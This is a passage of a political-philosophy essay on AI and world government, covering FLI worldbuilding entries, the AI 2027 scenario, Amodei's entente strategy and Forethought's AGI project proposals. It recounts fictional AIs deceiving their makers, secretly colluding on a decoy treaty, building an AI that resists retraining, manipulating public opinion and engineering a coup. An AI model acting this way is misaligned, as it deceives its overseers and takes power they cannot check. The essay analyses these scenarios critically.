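CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) summarises the entry under another name, "Meraki". The largest supercomputer ever built lies underground in Marie Byrd Land, a part of Antarctica that no country claims. It runs Core Central, an AI that directs other Cores for continents, regions and different parts of society. Messages take time to cross the planet, so each Core makes many of its own decisions. Most people rarely notice the Cores, which are too alien to talk to. People deal instead with Avatars, friendly AIs that often have bodies, take instructions from the Cores,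 and work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats.

In an episode of the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast, two of the makers, John Burden and Henry Shevlin, explained how countries joined. Regional unions such as the EU, which had begun as trading blocs, had already drawn closer together. Some countries then brought the AI into their administrations because it was useful. It looked for decisions that were fair and helpful to all the countries it served, and other countries joined after seeing the results. By 2043 every government was using it.

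Holdouts join out of self-interest, as they do under Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code. This involves more actual consent than Asimov's Federation, because each government decided to adopt the system. But as more countries joined, those that refused were at a greater disadvantage. One of the makers said that a leader would find it very hard to refuse something that so clearly raised living standards, and admitted being unsure how to feel about the gap in power between countries that had the AI and neighbours that didn't.

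What the governments agreed to also matters. Suppose a finance ministry adopts a Core in 2041 to forecast tax revenue. Four years later, the Core also plans the country's hospitals and schools, and the officials who used to do that planning have retired. The ministry agreed to a useful service, but no one ever asked the country whether it wanted to share a government with the rest of the world.

The makers do address that question. In 2045, at the end of their timeline, the countries are about to vote on merging into a single state. No world government exists yet, so the entry stays roughly within the rules. When the interviewer asked what the merger would change, one of the makers called it "not quite symbolic" and compared it to the EU becoming a federation after its economies had already grown together. Asimov's Regions were in much the same position when they founded their Federation.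 A no vote in "Core Central" would stop the merger, but the Cores would still be at work in every ministry.

The AI also favors unification. According to its makers, it is always trying to "nudge the world to be in a more unified place", and it may do things that are unpopular at first to persuade people of its longer-term view. Governments can campaign before a referendum without making the result worthless, but their opponents usually have advisers, newspapers and money of their own. This world has only one AGI, and by the time of the vote it has been advising every government for at least two years while its Avatars taught children and treated the sick. A large majority for unification would show that people wanted it, but not whether they would have wanted it without the AI's influence.

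The vote also raises the problem of who counts as the people. Burden and Shevlin didn't say in the interview whether a country that voted no could stay out.

### An inspector that the AI created

The main check on the Cores is the Preservation and Alignment Organisation, a specialised agency of the United Nations with about 10,000 human staff. Its officers make sure that Core Central takes account of values and cultures from around the world, and watch for Cores that go astray. Burden and Shevlin compared such a Core to a cancer that Core Central would probably cut out.

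CSER describes this organisation as the first social institution that an AI created. The AI set up its own supervisor, whereas under the United Nations Charter governments set up specialised agencies by agreement among themselves. Some of the inspectors are Avatars, which receive instructions from the Cores they inspect. The makers accept that the organisation can only preserve good aims that the builders gave the AI at the start. They described how Core Central could remove a faulty part of itself, but did not explain how anyone could remove Core Central.

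The makers wanted a single AGI because two powerful AIs might disagree slightly about what was best for humanity, and people could be caught in the struggle between them. Dante wanted a single monarch for much the same reason. Technology companies would ask why they couldn't build an AGI too, and one of the makers thought "proper outreach" would have to address this question.

The Cores also collect a great deal of personal data. The interviewer called the result a "mostly positive surveillance state". One of the makers had assumed that people could opt out, but added that those who opted in might get more benefits, creating a strong incentive to do so. Individuals, like countries, would then be free to refuse but worse off if they did.

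In one of the entry's short stories, some people campaign against integration and want their own local AI systems, less intelligent than the Cores but independent of them. When the interviewer asked what would become of these people, the speaker replied that, ideally, "whatever is causing this desire would be addressed and fixed". The speaker added that you can't make everyone happy all the time, that secessionist movements exist even within countries, and that this was a problem for Core Central and the government to face later.

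This answer would suit campaigners with a particular grievance, such as a neglected region or a language missing from the schools, but not people who simply want to decide for themselves, since only letting them go would satisfy them. Earlier holdouts may have been treated less patiently. A reader's notes on the site of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, say that after several runaway AI scares, nations faced sanctions if they wouldn't agree to rules requiring AI to be aligned and explainable. The notes are brief, and their writer gave up trying to understand what the Core was.

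One of the makers said that centralisation could be "tremendously helpful" against dangers such as climate change and nuclear war, where each country gains by leaving the effort to others, but also tremendously risky, because it could end in totalitarianism. The hope was that people and the AI would keep each other in check. Lara Mani, who brought the team together, called a unified world a nice goal to aim for but said she didn't know how realistic it was. The team added Cores for communities with different needs because they worried that a central AI would treat every region alike. This partly answers Walzer's fear that a global state would leave no room for separate cultures, but a local Core can depart from central policy only as far as Core Central allows.

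### Institutions that countries copy

"Peace Through Prophecy", by Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, also won a second prize. In their world, countries improve their own governments before signing a treaty on AI. Wagner (2022), in *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, describes each step.

In 2024 China encourages its local governments to automate paperwork with AI. Most provinces do little more than put services online, but some use AI models to adjust tax rates, or combine AI with prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. These provinces do well, and neighbouring cities and then rival superpowers copy them to get the same growth. Each reform makes the next one easier, because a government that forecasts well is better at spotting other improvements.

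The United States ends up with a version of futarchy, in which politicians choose the goals and market forecasts determine how to pursue them. Congress debates an index that combines measures such as life expectancy, social trust and GDP. Traders bet on whether a proposed law would raise or lower the index, and laws with good forecasts pass automatically, provided they respect rights and are easy to understand. "Core Central" raises the concern that any measure stops being a good guide once people start optimising for it, and the same concern applies here. A law could raise the index and still make life worse in a way the index doesn't measure.

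In both worlds the new system spreads because of growth, so both entries explain why countries coordinate. But countries keep more independence in Wagner's world, where Brazil and Indonesia adopt institutions that the EU has published for anyone to use. Brazil can later change or drop one of them without asking Brussels. In the other entry, a country that adopts a Core depends on an AI that also serves its rivals and has plans for everyone. Copying institutions leaves many governments in place, so it preserves most of the correctives that Bostrom's bad singleton lacks.

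The weak point in Wagner's story is that rulers don't always want what makes their countries rich. A president who lives on bribes has little reason to copy a system that checks every contract, even if neighbouring countries are growing faster. Wagner admits that in his story humanity "lucks out", and he doesn't expect the same luck in the real world.

### The Delhi Accords

Better government doesn't prevent an arms race in Wagner's world. During the 2030s governments nationalise most of the leading AI labs, and armed forces rush to use AI. In 2038, American and Chinese military systems in the South China Sea respond to each other's manoeuvres by recommending ever more aggressive positions, and for about a day each country wrongly believes that the other is invading it. High-level talks end the crisis, which people call the Flash Crash War. Wagner thinks today's governments would handle such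 a scare as feebly as they did Covid-19, but his reformed governments respond well because their markets and AI analysts quickly identify the danger.

The result is the Delhi Accords of 2040, an agreement between the superpowers. It merges the top AI labs into one international Alignment Project, which tries to make superintelligence safe. Governments take over chip factories and large computer clusters, ban dangerous research, and suppress advanced AI work outside the project. Companies and individuals can still use less powerful systems. The Accords also promise respect for rights, and they cap inequality and the pace of economic growth.

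Wagner says the superpowers sign because the future has become so strange that nobody can tell who would win a race. They therefore choose terms as if from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, though their ignorance is only partial, since a country knows whether it has a leading lab to hand over. But unlike Rawls's imaginary choosers, these governments actually sign, so Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts doesn't apply to them.

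It does apply to everyone else. An agreement between superpowers would affect a small country that makes chip-making equipment, or one that wants its own advanced AI, whether or not that country had signed. Wagner lists no provisions for joining or leaving. There is a good defence of the controls on chips and research, because they resemble forcing a neighbour to give up a weapon. The caps on growth and inequality are harder to defend that way. Wagner includes them for fairness and to avoid geopolitical competition, but a poor country that wants to grow at 15% a year isn't threatening anyone.

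The Accords are provisional, meant to help humanity get safely to the next step. Until then, the most advanced AI designs exist only in the project's secure labs. Several research teams there try different methods and look for flaws in one another's work, which should catch technical mistakes but wouldn't settle who directs the project. If the project succeeded, whoever directed it could become a de facto world government, like the board of Forethought's AGI project.

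### Worlds that stayed apart, and a world that made room

Other teams imagined much less unity. In "Hall of Mirrors", a third-prize entry, AI splits society into media bubbles whose inhabitants can't agree on what is real, according to Future of Life Institute notes. Wagner's podcast overview, *FLI podcast series Imagine A World*, describes a Kenyan team's world of digital nations without fixed territory, and another world where countries fight each other in a virtual competition because human nature has been slow to change. The "Core Central" team chose to bring the world under one system, which the contest did not require.

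First prize went to "To Light" by Mako Yass, who discussed it in another episode of the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* series. In his world, researchers learn to read what an AI really expects to happen. They might find that a new system expects humans to be extinct within 50 years of its release. Fear of such findings leads countries to form a global alliance that builds a safe AGI. Everyone then receives an equal share of humanity's future resources, although Yass said he didn't know exactly how this would work. Somebody would have to take those resources from the people who expected to own them, or persuade those people to give them up.

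Yass gives more thought to refusal than the makers of "Core Central" do. Some people in his world reject a drug that prevents most diseases and greatly extends life, and they live in simpler communities closer to nature. Others keep trying to change their minds, but nobody forces them to take the drug, and they can take it later. Yass said that for the future to be positive, "there has to be space" for them. This refusal is easier to accommodate than most because turning down the drug endangers nobody else, whereas a country that stayed out of the alliance and built its own AGI might put everyone at risk.

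### Whether leaving something out endorses it

It would be unfair to read these entries as proposals for rule without consent, because the teams didn't write the rules and most of their answers had to be under 250 words. That left little room to explain how a world authority would be founded or how it would treat its opponents, and a team that doesn't mention countries that refuse to join hasn't recommended using force against them. The institute attached a notice to its podcast episodes saying that it did not endorse the ideas in them, and Anna Yelizarova, who organised the contest with Aguirre, said they were not "pushing for any particular future". Wagner described the task as telling the most realistic story possible under unrealistic constraints, and asked readers not to treat his entry, or any other, as evidence that things will turn out fine. Mani said that some of her team, who study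 catastrophes for a living, had hardly ever tried to think hopefully about the future before.

The institute wanted the entries to offer hope, but it also expected their timelines to serve as roadmaps, and said the answers about safety and arms races might suggest policies for it to investigate and possibly advocate. At a similar event in 2019, participants imagined AI assistants with a legal duty to act in their users' interests, and according to Aguirre the idea led to two published papers. Someone could take up the Delhi Accords' ban on outside AI research in the same way, and would then need to know who may enforce it against a country that never signed.

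The entries also had to be aspirational, so each team was describing a world that people would want to live in, not just one it expected, as a forecaster might. Whether someone would want to live under Core Central depends partly on what would happen if they objected to it, so a reader needs to know this to judge the entry by the contest's standard.

"Core Central" does address the subject, with a vote at the end of its timeline and campaigners against integration in one of its stories. It places the vote after every government has come to rely on the AI, and it leaves the campaigners' future for the AI and the government to settle.

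## The world government at the end of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) introduces a world government in one sentence near its end. Countries join this "highly-federalized" government, which has "United Nations branding but obvious US control". The AI Futures Project published the scenario (a dated, detailed story of a possible future) in April 2025. More than a million people read it within weeks, including US Vice President JD Vance, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

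AI 2027 is a story developed by repeatedly asking what would happen next. It splits in October 2027, when a committee has to decide whether to keep using an AI that seems to be deceiving its makers. In one ending the committee keeps using it, and in 2030 a successor kills almost everyone. The "slowdown" ending was written second, to show a more hopeful outcome from the same starting point. People keep control of AI, poverty disappears and settlers spread through the solar system. Politically, this ending is about how ten to twenty people in the United States come to control the technology that runs the world.

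### A committee created by a contract

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, leads the world in AI. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. The government responds by expanding its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers establish that Agent-4 has been lying to them, shut it down, and start again with models whose reasoning they can read.

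In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry for national defence, to shut down the AGI projects of five rival companies. OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. The rivals' leaders could fight this in court but accept it in return for a place in the merged project. The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President.

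The full committee must approve any change to the AIs' goals and rules, and its formal orders outrank those of any single leader. Every member can read the logs of every other member's conversations with the AIs, so no member can secretly use the AIs to plot against the rest. These rules are sensible, but they mainly protect the members from one another. Outsiders have no comparable way to see what the committee is doing or to stop it.

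With an AI's help, the committee's members discuss whether the rules should balance everyone's interests equally, and whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans. They mostly try to avoid answering, so Näsström's problem of who the people are remains unsolved while the committee's AIs grow more powerful every month.

### A treaty with hidden terms

By the summer of 2028 the United States and China are both building robot armies. OpenBrain's superintelligence, Safer-4, is loyal to the Americans who control it. The superintelligence built by the Chinese company DeepCent, DeepCent-2, doesn't care about China but has convinced Beijing that it is loyal.

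In July, without telling its government, DeepCent-2 asks Safer-4 for a deal. Safer-4 replies that it will one day help its masters fill the universe with colonies "populated by Americans and their allies". The two AIs divide the resources of space between them. Safer-4 gets the larger share because its side is stronger, and it can do almost whatever it likes on Earth. If it wants to replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state, DeepCent-2 will agree in return for a few percent more of space.

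The AIs also write a decoy treaty for the public, which promises peace and gives both countries nearly everything they want. Neither AI trusts the other, so they design a third, Consensus-1, to put enforcing their agreement above any later order or attempt to retrain it. Both countries then replace their computer chips with new ones that can run only treaty-abiding AIs. The machinery that enforces the decoy treaty also secretly enforces the real one.

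The countries don't need to replace every chip. If one side broke the agreement when the work was 30% complete, it would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's. If a government later hid an illegal data centre, its own machines would search for it. This is close to a self-enforcing treaty, which Bostrom's definition of a singleton would cover. However, two AIs negotiated this one, and only one of them told its government the truth.

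Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing the decoy story. American diplomats had already warned the Chinese that DeepCent-2 was probably disloyal, but the Chinese suspected a trick. Both governments approve the treaty, and people on both sides of the Pacific are overjoyed.

### Approval without the terms

China's agreement is the easier case, because its negotiator betrayed the country for a share of outer space. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state declare its consent invalid if another party to the negotiations corrupted its representative. The drafters were thinking of diplomats bribed with money, but a share of space would seem to qualify as a bribe too. China would gain little from this right, though, since Consensus-1 would go on enforcing the treaty.

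The Americans' approval counts for more. Their elected President knew the real terms, and voters normally leave negotiations to their leaders. Suppose a nurse in Ohio cheers the treaty because her son won't have to fight in a war. The peace is real, but she has never heard that a machine with no concern for human beings now owns part of space, or that the deal set terms for overthrowing the Chinese government. Perhaps she would have accepted all this for the sake of peace. That would be hypothetical consent, and Dworkin's objection applies to it. If peace was worth these terms, that is a reason for the treaty, but it doesn't mean she agreed to them.

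Her good opinion of AI may not be entirely her own either. In May, two months before the deal, OpenBrain had released a smaller version of Safer-4 with undisclosed instructions to improve public sentiment around AI.

The 2028 presidential election could have fixed some of this. The committee lets both major parties use its AIs on mostly equal terms, partly out of idealism and partly because somebody might otherwise talk to the press. The Vice President is running for president, and voters at public meetings ask him who controls the AIs. He mentions a group of national security experts and technocrats but gives no details. His opponent wants Congress to take control, but the Vice President says Congress would be too slow. He wins easily. Voters therefore know that an unelected group controls the AIs and choose the candidate who defends it, which gives the committee some approval. They can't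 approve or reject the hidden terms, because neither candidate has told them there are any.

Everyone else had even less say. The AIs divided up space on behalf of two countries, although the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars any nation from appropriating it. Brazil and Nigeria had as much claim to the asteroids as anyone, but they were not at the negotiations.

### Elections after a coup

Around 2030, large pro-democracy protests break out in China. The government tries to suppress them, but its own AI systems sabotage the effort. The protests lead to a "magnificently orchestrated, bloodless, and drone-assisted coup", followed by democratic elections. Superintelligences in the US and China had been planning the coup for years.

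Elections can make up for a coup. In 1974 Portuguese army officers overthrew a dictatorship with very little bloodshed, and a year later voters elected an assembly that wrote a new constitution. Few people now call Portugal's government illegitimate because of how it began. China's old government had never faced a competitive national election, so the coup didn't overrule any choice Chinese voters had made. The protesters got democracy, which is presumably what they wanted.

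But the Portuguese could elect people who opposed the officers, and the new constitution could remove the army from politics, as it eventually did. In the scenario, Chinese voters can replace their president, but Consensus-1 will still put the treaty ahead of the new president's orders. The elections could give China a government that is legitimate at home but has no power to reject an agreement that two AIs made while deceiving its predecessor.

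It also matters whether the elections are real. In an appendix on power grabs, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a "superficial democracy" in which AIs fake elections, or manipulate opinion so well that they don't have to. They don't say that this happens in China, but Chinese voters would have trouble finding out if it did, because the AIs that planned the coup could also be explaining the ballot to them.

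Even after a perfectly fair election, the world government would still need a separate decision. As with the dictator's subjects in Kleingeld's argument, people who voted for a new parliament in Beijing would not have agreed to "obvious US control" just by voting.

### What each state would have had to accept

Before 2030, most of the world does little in the story except complain. In October 2027, America's allies discover that it has been placating them with glimpses of obsolete AI models. European leaders accuse America of "creating rogue AGI" and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in. In February 2028, Russia hints at "strategic countermeasures". Some European leaders want their own AI programme, but Europe's AI capabilities aren't good enough. The Middle East, Africa and South America are mentioned in only one sentence, which says they "watch uneasily,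 recognizing their growing irrelevance in global affairs". A year later, basic income and foreign aid have ended poverty in developing countries.

Then countries join the world government. AI 2027 says that events like those in China happen elsewhere, and that international conflicts tend to fade away or end in America's favour. It doesn't say whether every country joins, or what happens to one that refuses.

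Russia has thousands of nuclear weapons and resents American power, so something must have changed for it to sign. Perhaps it had a coup of its own and the new government wanted to join. Perhaps the terms were generous, or AI had made its missiles useless and it had no choice. Its signature would be much better evidence of consent in some of these cases than in others.

Each member of the European Union would have to ratify such a treaty under its own constitution, and Ireland would almost certainly need a referendum. Europeans might well accept the treaty to end war and disease, but they would be free to refuse only if they had some assurance that they could stay outside it and still defend themselves and buy medicines.

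Poorer countries would find it harder to refuse. Suppose that Kenya's parliament votes on membership in 2030, when many Kenyans live on aid from an economy run by American AIs. Even without a threat, members of parliament might wonder how a no vote would affect the payments. AI 2027 never suggests that aid depends on membership, but a yes vote would show consent only if parliament could be confident that the aid would continue either way.

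The United States would also have to change its position. Common Dreams reported that the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi in 2026 that "we totally reject global governance of AI". He objected to bureaucracy and centralised control, which Washington might mind less if it were in control.

The United Nations in the scenario is presumably little more than a name. The real UN's work on AI includes a global dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, was the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states together. Turning the UN into a government would mean amending its Charter, which any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block. Either Russia, China, Britain and France all ratified a government that America controls, or the founders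 only borrowed the UN's name and avoided the one procedure that would have required those countries' agreement.

"Highly-federalized" suggests that members keep wide powers over their own affairs, so they might give up less by joining than it seems. On Kleingeld's reading, Kant would have approved of a federation that states joined willingly. But a federation that one member obviously controls looks much like the universal monarchy he warned against.

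### Who rules the future

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't present any of this as what they want. They state twice that the slowdown ending isn't a recommendation, and they write that "It does not represent a plan we actually think we should aim for." They call it their best guess at how humanity might muddle through, with luck and with "virtuous people winning power struggles". They add that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be aiming for something similar, and invite the companies to write down what they are aiming for instead. The word "branding" isn't admiring either, and as with the worldbuilding entries, omitting an account of the founding doesn't amount to endorsing founding a government that way.

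AI 2027 also gives far more space to who controls the AIs than to the world government. Its appendix "So who rules the future?" argues that the arrangement of 2028 can't last. The committee has the real power but mostly leaves democratic politics alone. AI is by then so cheap that ordinary people can use it to investigate who runs their country, and once they understand the committee's position, they will demand that it hand its power to democratic institutions. The committee must then either give way or use its AIs to subvert democracy.

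The committee might give up control because some members prefer to share power. If others plotted against democracy, these members could alert the press or Congress. Congress would be helpless against a united committee with every AI on its side, but if the committee were divided, no faction could use the AIs for itself. Undecided members might then be unwilling to defend the less democratic side in public. Control could pass to Congress and eventually to the public.

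Alternatively, the committee might keep its power. Some members have no scruples and could purge or buy off the rest. Others may have committed crimes while rising to power and fear what superintelligent investigators would find if power were shared more widely. Safer-4's successors could offer them a plan with no violence and almost no risk of failure, perhaps one that even looked democratic. According to AI 2027, both outcomes are plausible, and the struggle would probably have taken place in 2028, so by 2030 the members would know who had won even if nobody else did.

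Even the better outcome is better mainly for Americans. AI 2027 argues that a larger group is more likely to include a meaningful number of people who care about outsiders. That is probably true, but a Kenyan would depend on the kindness of American legislators she can't vote out. In Pettit's terms, she would still be dominated, however kind they were. The appendix doesn't explain how the "public" that regains power might come to include her.

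When Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo in September 2025 whether a very good future would have a world government, he answered that the values of perhaps ten AI minds might decide almost everything, and that it was terrifying to think of one to 100 people choosing those values. He would rather have a vote in which everyone took part, leading to rights for all humans and a share of the profits for each. According to the written summary of the interview, he considers the slowdown ending a "terrifying path". *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the introduction to a 2026 interview, describes the whole scenario as ending in extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power". The group's later recommendation, AI 2040, calls for a deal between all major world powers, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

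Others doubt that events would go even this well. Max Harms, in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), calls the ending "an exercise in hope". He expects a president with such AIs to use them to stay in office, and can't see what would keep politics stable while people fear oligarchy and some regard owning an AI as slavery. The AI Futures Project itself, in a later scenario called *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, considers it plausible that Agent-4 would fight back when OpenBrain tried to shut it down.

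### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputes that everyone else would be helpless. In *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), he objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while other people's economies and defences stay roughly where they were. He finds this inconsistent with a story in which medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can at least fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

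Buterin mainly disputes the other ending, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. He estimates that cleaner air, instant testing and stronger immune systems might together cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 10 to 20. Defences wouldn't have to be perfect, because a good chance of partial failure might deter an AI from attacking. But they would work only if no single AI controlled the security forces everywhere, could hack every country's defences at once, or had persuaded people that they needed no protection.

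The same objection applies to the world government. Countries seem to join it because they have nothing left to bargain with. If India or France had built AI nearly as capable as the leading system, they could have demanded better terms or stayed out.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that he saw no contradiction. The wonderful new technologies arrive, but OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs develop almost all of them, because the leading companies have absorbed or squashed their competitors. If those two centres of power make a deal, "the whole rest of the world gets cut out." He added that a secure electricity grid wouldn't save France in the first ending, because France would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. Abram Demski, another commenter, pointed out that people would be relying on the AIs to invent defences against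 those same AIs.

Tom Davidson was less pessimistic. He thought a country or company six months behind could probably still protect itself, because building physical infrastructure takes years, and he saw this as a reason not to merge all the AI projects into one. Lukas Finnveden answered that several disloyal AIs might combine against humanity and divide the spoils, much as DeepCent-2 proposes to do with Safer-4.

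Kokotajlo's reply shows that the story is consistent, but also how much depends on the merger. In the slowdown ending, the American companies merge because the President shuts down five of them. He might have left them open, or shared the technology with allies who were already furious at getting obsolete models. Kokotajlo can fairly answer that power would tend to concentrate anyway, because huge data centres have such an advantage over small ones. That would leave fewer rivals, though not necessarily just two.

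His French example is also less decisive in the slowdown ending. France could stay out of a world government without winning a war if it made forcing it in too difficult or bloody for the people who control Safer-4, who seem to prefer coups without bloodshed. Modest defences could give a country a real choice against rulers like that, even if they were useless against a machine willing to kill everyone.

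Kokotajlo and Buterin agree on more than their exchange suggests. Both worry about assuming that a single well-behaved AI hegemon is the only way forward. Kokotajlo wants countries to govern AGI together, through an arrangement that would be a hegemon only in roughly the sense that the UN Security Council is one. Noah Weinberger, a politics student, replied that the permanent members' vetoes put a binding treaty far out of reach.

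Buterin also asks how humanity would ever stop depending on one superintelligent mind after the slowdown succeeded. Consensus-1 makes this harder because it puts the treaty ahead of every later order. Even a world parliament freely elected by everyone could change the treaty only if the two AIs had included a way to amend it, and AI 2027 doesn't specify whether they did.

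## A coalition of democracies that becomes the world's government

In AI 2027, the United States comes to control a world government almost as a by-product of its race with China. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had earlier suggested that democracies should set out to win that race and then invite everyone else to join them. He called this an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay mostly about how AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty.

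Amodei's coalition would secure its supply of AI chips, build quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority, which he called the stick, and offer a share of AI's benefits, the carrot, to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become more isolated, until they too preferred the offer to fighting "a superior foe". At best, Amodei hoped, this would lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

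Elsewhere in the essay he is careful about consent. He asks how poor countries might adopt AI economic advisers without losing their self-determination, and he doesn't think it is ethical to coerce people who opt out of AI's benefits. But the coalition would put more pressure on a government, because a president who turned down its offer would be refusing medicines that neighbouring countries were getting, while facing an alliance he couldn't fight. If he signed, his signature wouldn't show whether he had agreed gladly or out of fear.

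Amodei doesn't explain how the coalition would make decisions, what it must not do with its superior weapons, or whether countries that joined late would get a vote as well as the medicines. He gives the subject only a few paragraphs and calls the strategy his current guess. A strong alliance also doesn't necessarily become a government, since NATO has been stronger than most of its neighbours for decades without governing them. But those neighbours could hope to catch up or find another protector, and an "eternal 1991" would require that countries outside the coalition never did either.

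### Amodei's later limits

In January 2025, in an essay about the Chinese company DeepSeek, Amodei argued that export controls on chips could produce a "unipolar" world, at least for a time, in which only the United States and its allies had the most powerful AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors most likely to misuse AI to seize power, and democracies that lead in AI second. Democracies normally have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own citizens, but a government could get around those safeguards with AI weapons and surveillance because so few people are needed to run them. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

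He would therefore ban democracies from using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. He wants close oversight of autonomous weapons, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive, because he fears too few people will have their "fingers on the button".

These limits mainly protect the coalition's own citizens. Amodei also wants an international taboo on the worst abuses of AI, including some offensive uses of autonomous weapons, but he expects a dominant coalition to "contain" autocracies and restrict their abuses. He raises the possibility that people can no longer accept autocracy as a form of government. He doesn't propose overthrowing anyone, but a coalition that could easily overthrow autocracies might treat that possibility as a reason to do it. Many people living under dictators might welcome an overthrow, but, as Kleingeld argued about Kant, they could want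 to be rid of a dictator without wanting the government that outsiders had in mind for them.

Amodei described the coalition most fully in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips, defend one another, coordinate their safety rules and reject AI-powered repression. Each would keep "full authority over its own affairs", and the coalition would grow gradually, ideally until it included the whole world. It would make membership attractive and "the costs of remaining outside it clear". The European Union also sets conditions for joining, but its members remain sovereign partly because they can leave. Amodei doesn't mention a right to leave or a voting rule. He writes that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, but each country would apply the checks he lists, such as requiring autonomous weapons to obey court orders, only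 within its own borders.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets a more modest goal than an "eternal 1991". It calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, which would let democracies set the rules and get favourable terms from authoritarian states. It also rejects the idea that there is a point after which one side has won for good.

By September 2026 Amodei was also seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. The last of three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* is for democracies to coordinate with them on slowing AI down, as far as that is possible and verifiable. He still wanted to preserve the American lead. But in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, which is roughly what the entente would offer it.

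Others reject the strategy altogether. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls it fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, regardless of its ethics. A critic in Current Affairs objects to dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies when the coalition's strongest member had just invaded a sovereign country. Amodei partly concedes this point by ranking leading democracies as the second most dangerous actor. If he is right, the coalition's other members need some way to restrain a leading democracy.

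### How a project turns into a government

Forethought considers whether the coalition could end up governing everyone, a possibility Amodei doesn't address. The argument in its 2026 note on AGI and world government, mentioned at the start, depends on the builders being able to make the AI pursue the aims they choose, since otherwise the AI would be in charge. It also depends on a large intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and on progress staying fast long enough to leave everyone else far behind.

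The project must also need little from outsiders while this happens. If it had to keep buying chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, the Dutch could stop it. Finally, the project's rivals must fail to react in time. They could, for instance, threaten war unless they get a copy of the AI. Forethought thinks that if all these conditions held, the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm every other military without bloodshed and claim the resources of space for itself.

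Some of these conditions look more likely than others. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that this was happening across the industry. That is evidence for a fast intelligence explosion, but not for one that a single project would control.

Forethought then proposes how to design a project that might become a government. It argues only that this possibility is a reason to favor certain features, since other reasons might outweigh it.

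First, a government should lead the project rather than a company. A company's AI would probably answer to its chief executive, or to a board that he could outwit or persuade to join him. Corporate boards weren't designed to hold political power, and Forethought adds that they are untested at it. The closest precedent may be the East India Company, which Amodei cites as a company that took on the qualities of a state. It ruled much of India until a rebellion led the British government to take over in 1858. Forethought likewise expects governments to seize a private AGI project eventually, and would rather they planned the takeover than rushed it. It concedes that government control could concentrate power further, because companies face more checks than governments do.

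Second, several governments should share control. Forethought illustrates this by supposing a 20% chance that the leader of a democracy wants to become a dictator. If four leaders had to agree before the project could become autocratic, the chance would fall to about 0.16% (0.2⁴). This assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent, but authoritarian movements often rise in many countries at once, as they did in Europe between the world wars. Shared control would still help, since even leaders with the same ambitions might not trust one another.

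However, sharing control makes a world government more likely. Forethought observes that a group of countries would have more military power than a single country, might include the whole chip supply chain and would face fewer potential adversaries. If the Dutch were members, for example, they couldn't stop the project from outside. People outside the coalition would be less likely to be ruled by a dictatorship, but they would find it harder to resist whoever ruled them.

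### Nine founders and 52% of the votes

Forethought's other proposals limit the project to democracies, make the arrangement temporary, give each country a fixed, weighted share of the votes, and offer benefits and assurances to outsiders. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns these ideas into a draft treaty. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan is too, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

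The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% between them. Later members could buy up to 23%, and the last 10% would go to countries that follow the project's rules. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions, such as what aims to give the AI, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block one.

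The key factor in Forethought's simple model is the number of leaders who would have to conspire. For ordinary decisions under this treaty, one leader is enough. Forethought defends the American majority as necessary to get the United States to join. It also admits that the membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks the likely alternative is for one country to decide everything.

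### Eight orders of magnitude

Forethought's least controversial argument for leaving most countries out is feasibility. Forethought also argues that including them would add relatively little. Going from one ruler to a hundred million people represented is a gain of eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more.

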